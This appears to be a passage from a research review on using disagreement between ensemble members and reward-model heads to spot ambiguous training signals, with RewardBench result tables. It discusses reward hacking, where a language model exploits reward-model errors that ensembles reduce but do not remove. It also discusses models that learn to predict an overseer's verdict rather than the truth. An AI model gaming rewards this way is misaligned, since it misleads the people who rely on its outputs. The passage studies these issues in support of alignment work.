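*DADAgger* (2023) uses disagreement to decide when an agent learning by imitation should consult an expert. The agent queries the expert only in a set percentage of the states it visits, those with the most disagreement, so the expert's workload is known in advance. Instead of training several networks, the method switches off random units in a single network and compares the outputs. This saves computing time, but if that network has learned to go right, its variants will probably all go right too.

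### Disagreement between reward models

A reward model typically learns from people's choices between pairs of answers. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) trained several reward heads identically on one shared model. The heads scored the same answers differently on RewardBench's chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning tests. The paper attributes this to limited data and randomness in training, and regards the differences as meaningful. Some may be harmless, though. Training on pairs usually determines only the difference between two answers' scores, so two heads can rank all answers alike while their scores differ by a constant. Pairs that the heads rank in opposite order would be better evidence that they rely on conflicting cues.

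*Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting* (Lee, Williams and colleagues, 2024) uses a few labels to decide which heads of a reward model to trust. The method attaches 100 heads to the model and adds the output of a fixed random network to each to keep them diverse. For a new user or task, it uses a few labeled pairs of answers to weight head k in proportion to e^(−mₖ), where mₖ is the number of pairs the head ranks wrongly. A head with no mistakes therefore counts about 20 times as much as one with three. The table gives overall accuracy on RewardBench.

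| Reward model | 2 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 88.4% | 94.0% |
| Heads averaged equally | 87.1% | 94.0% |
| Weighted with 1 labeled pair per task | 86.5% | 94.3% |
| Weighted with 5 pairs | 88.5% | 94.7% |
| Weighted with 10 pairs | 89.7% | 95.0% |
| Best possible weights, chosen on the test data | 93.1% | 97.2% |

Averaging the heads equally did not improve the result, so the gains came from the labels. With the smaller model, using a single label made the result slightly worse. Using ten labels closed less than half of the gap between equal and ideal weights for either model, so some combinations of the heads were better than those found with a few labels.

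The method also did not improve performance on four benchmarks with other kinds of distribution shift. The researchers suspect that the right behavior on these benchmarks was outside the range the heads covered. Reweighting can only choose among interpretations the heads have learned.

Ensembles of reward models can also make it harder for a language model to earn reward by exploiting one reward model's errors. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that ensembles reduce this reward hacking but don't eliminate it. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in its literature review. Comparing an ensemble's members doesn't reveal an error they all share, just as comparing five models that follow the same proxy doesn't reveal a conflict.

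### Who supplies the deciding answer

The methods differ in how they decide between the candidates and in what they then correct.

| Study | Source of the decision | What changes afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues (DivDis) | Usually 16 correct labels from the benchmark | One head supplies all answers |
| Armstrong and colleagues | A person's choice between two images | The agent trains further with the chosen reward |
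| Trinh and colleagues | An agent trained on the new levels | The expert chooses single actions, and the original agent stays the same |
| Lee, Williams and colleagues | Up to 10 labeled pairs per task | The weights of the heads |

DivDis and reward-head reweighting request labels whether or not the data are ambiguous. They are designed to choose between interpretations, so their accuracy figures don't indicate how well they would detect ambiguity. To use DivDis as a detector, a designer would have to set a threshold for disagreement and measure how often ordinary inputs exceed it.

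All of these methods depend on someone who can answer correctly when the cues conflict. The engineer who labels computer code in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* can't do this when the flaws are very subtle. A model that reports whether the code is correct and one that predicts the engineer's verdict would disagree about such code, so the test would detect the ambiguity. But using the engineer's label to choose between them would select the model that predicts the engineer's verdict.

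More labels from the same engineer would only strengthen the wrong choice. The disagreement would still be useful if it led someone to check those programs more reliably, for example by running them on many more test cases.
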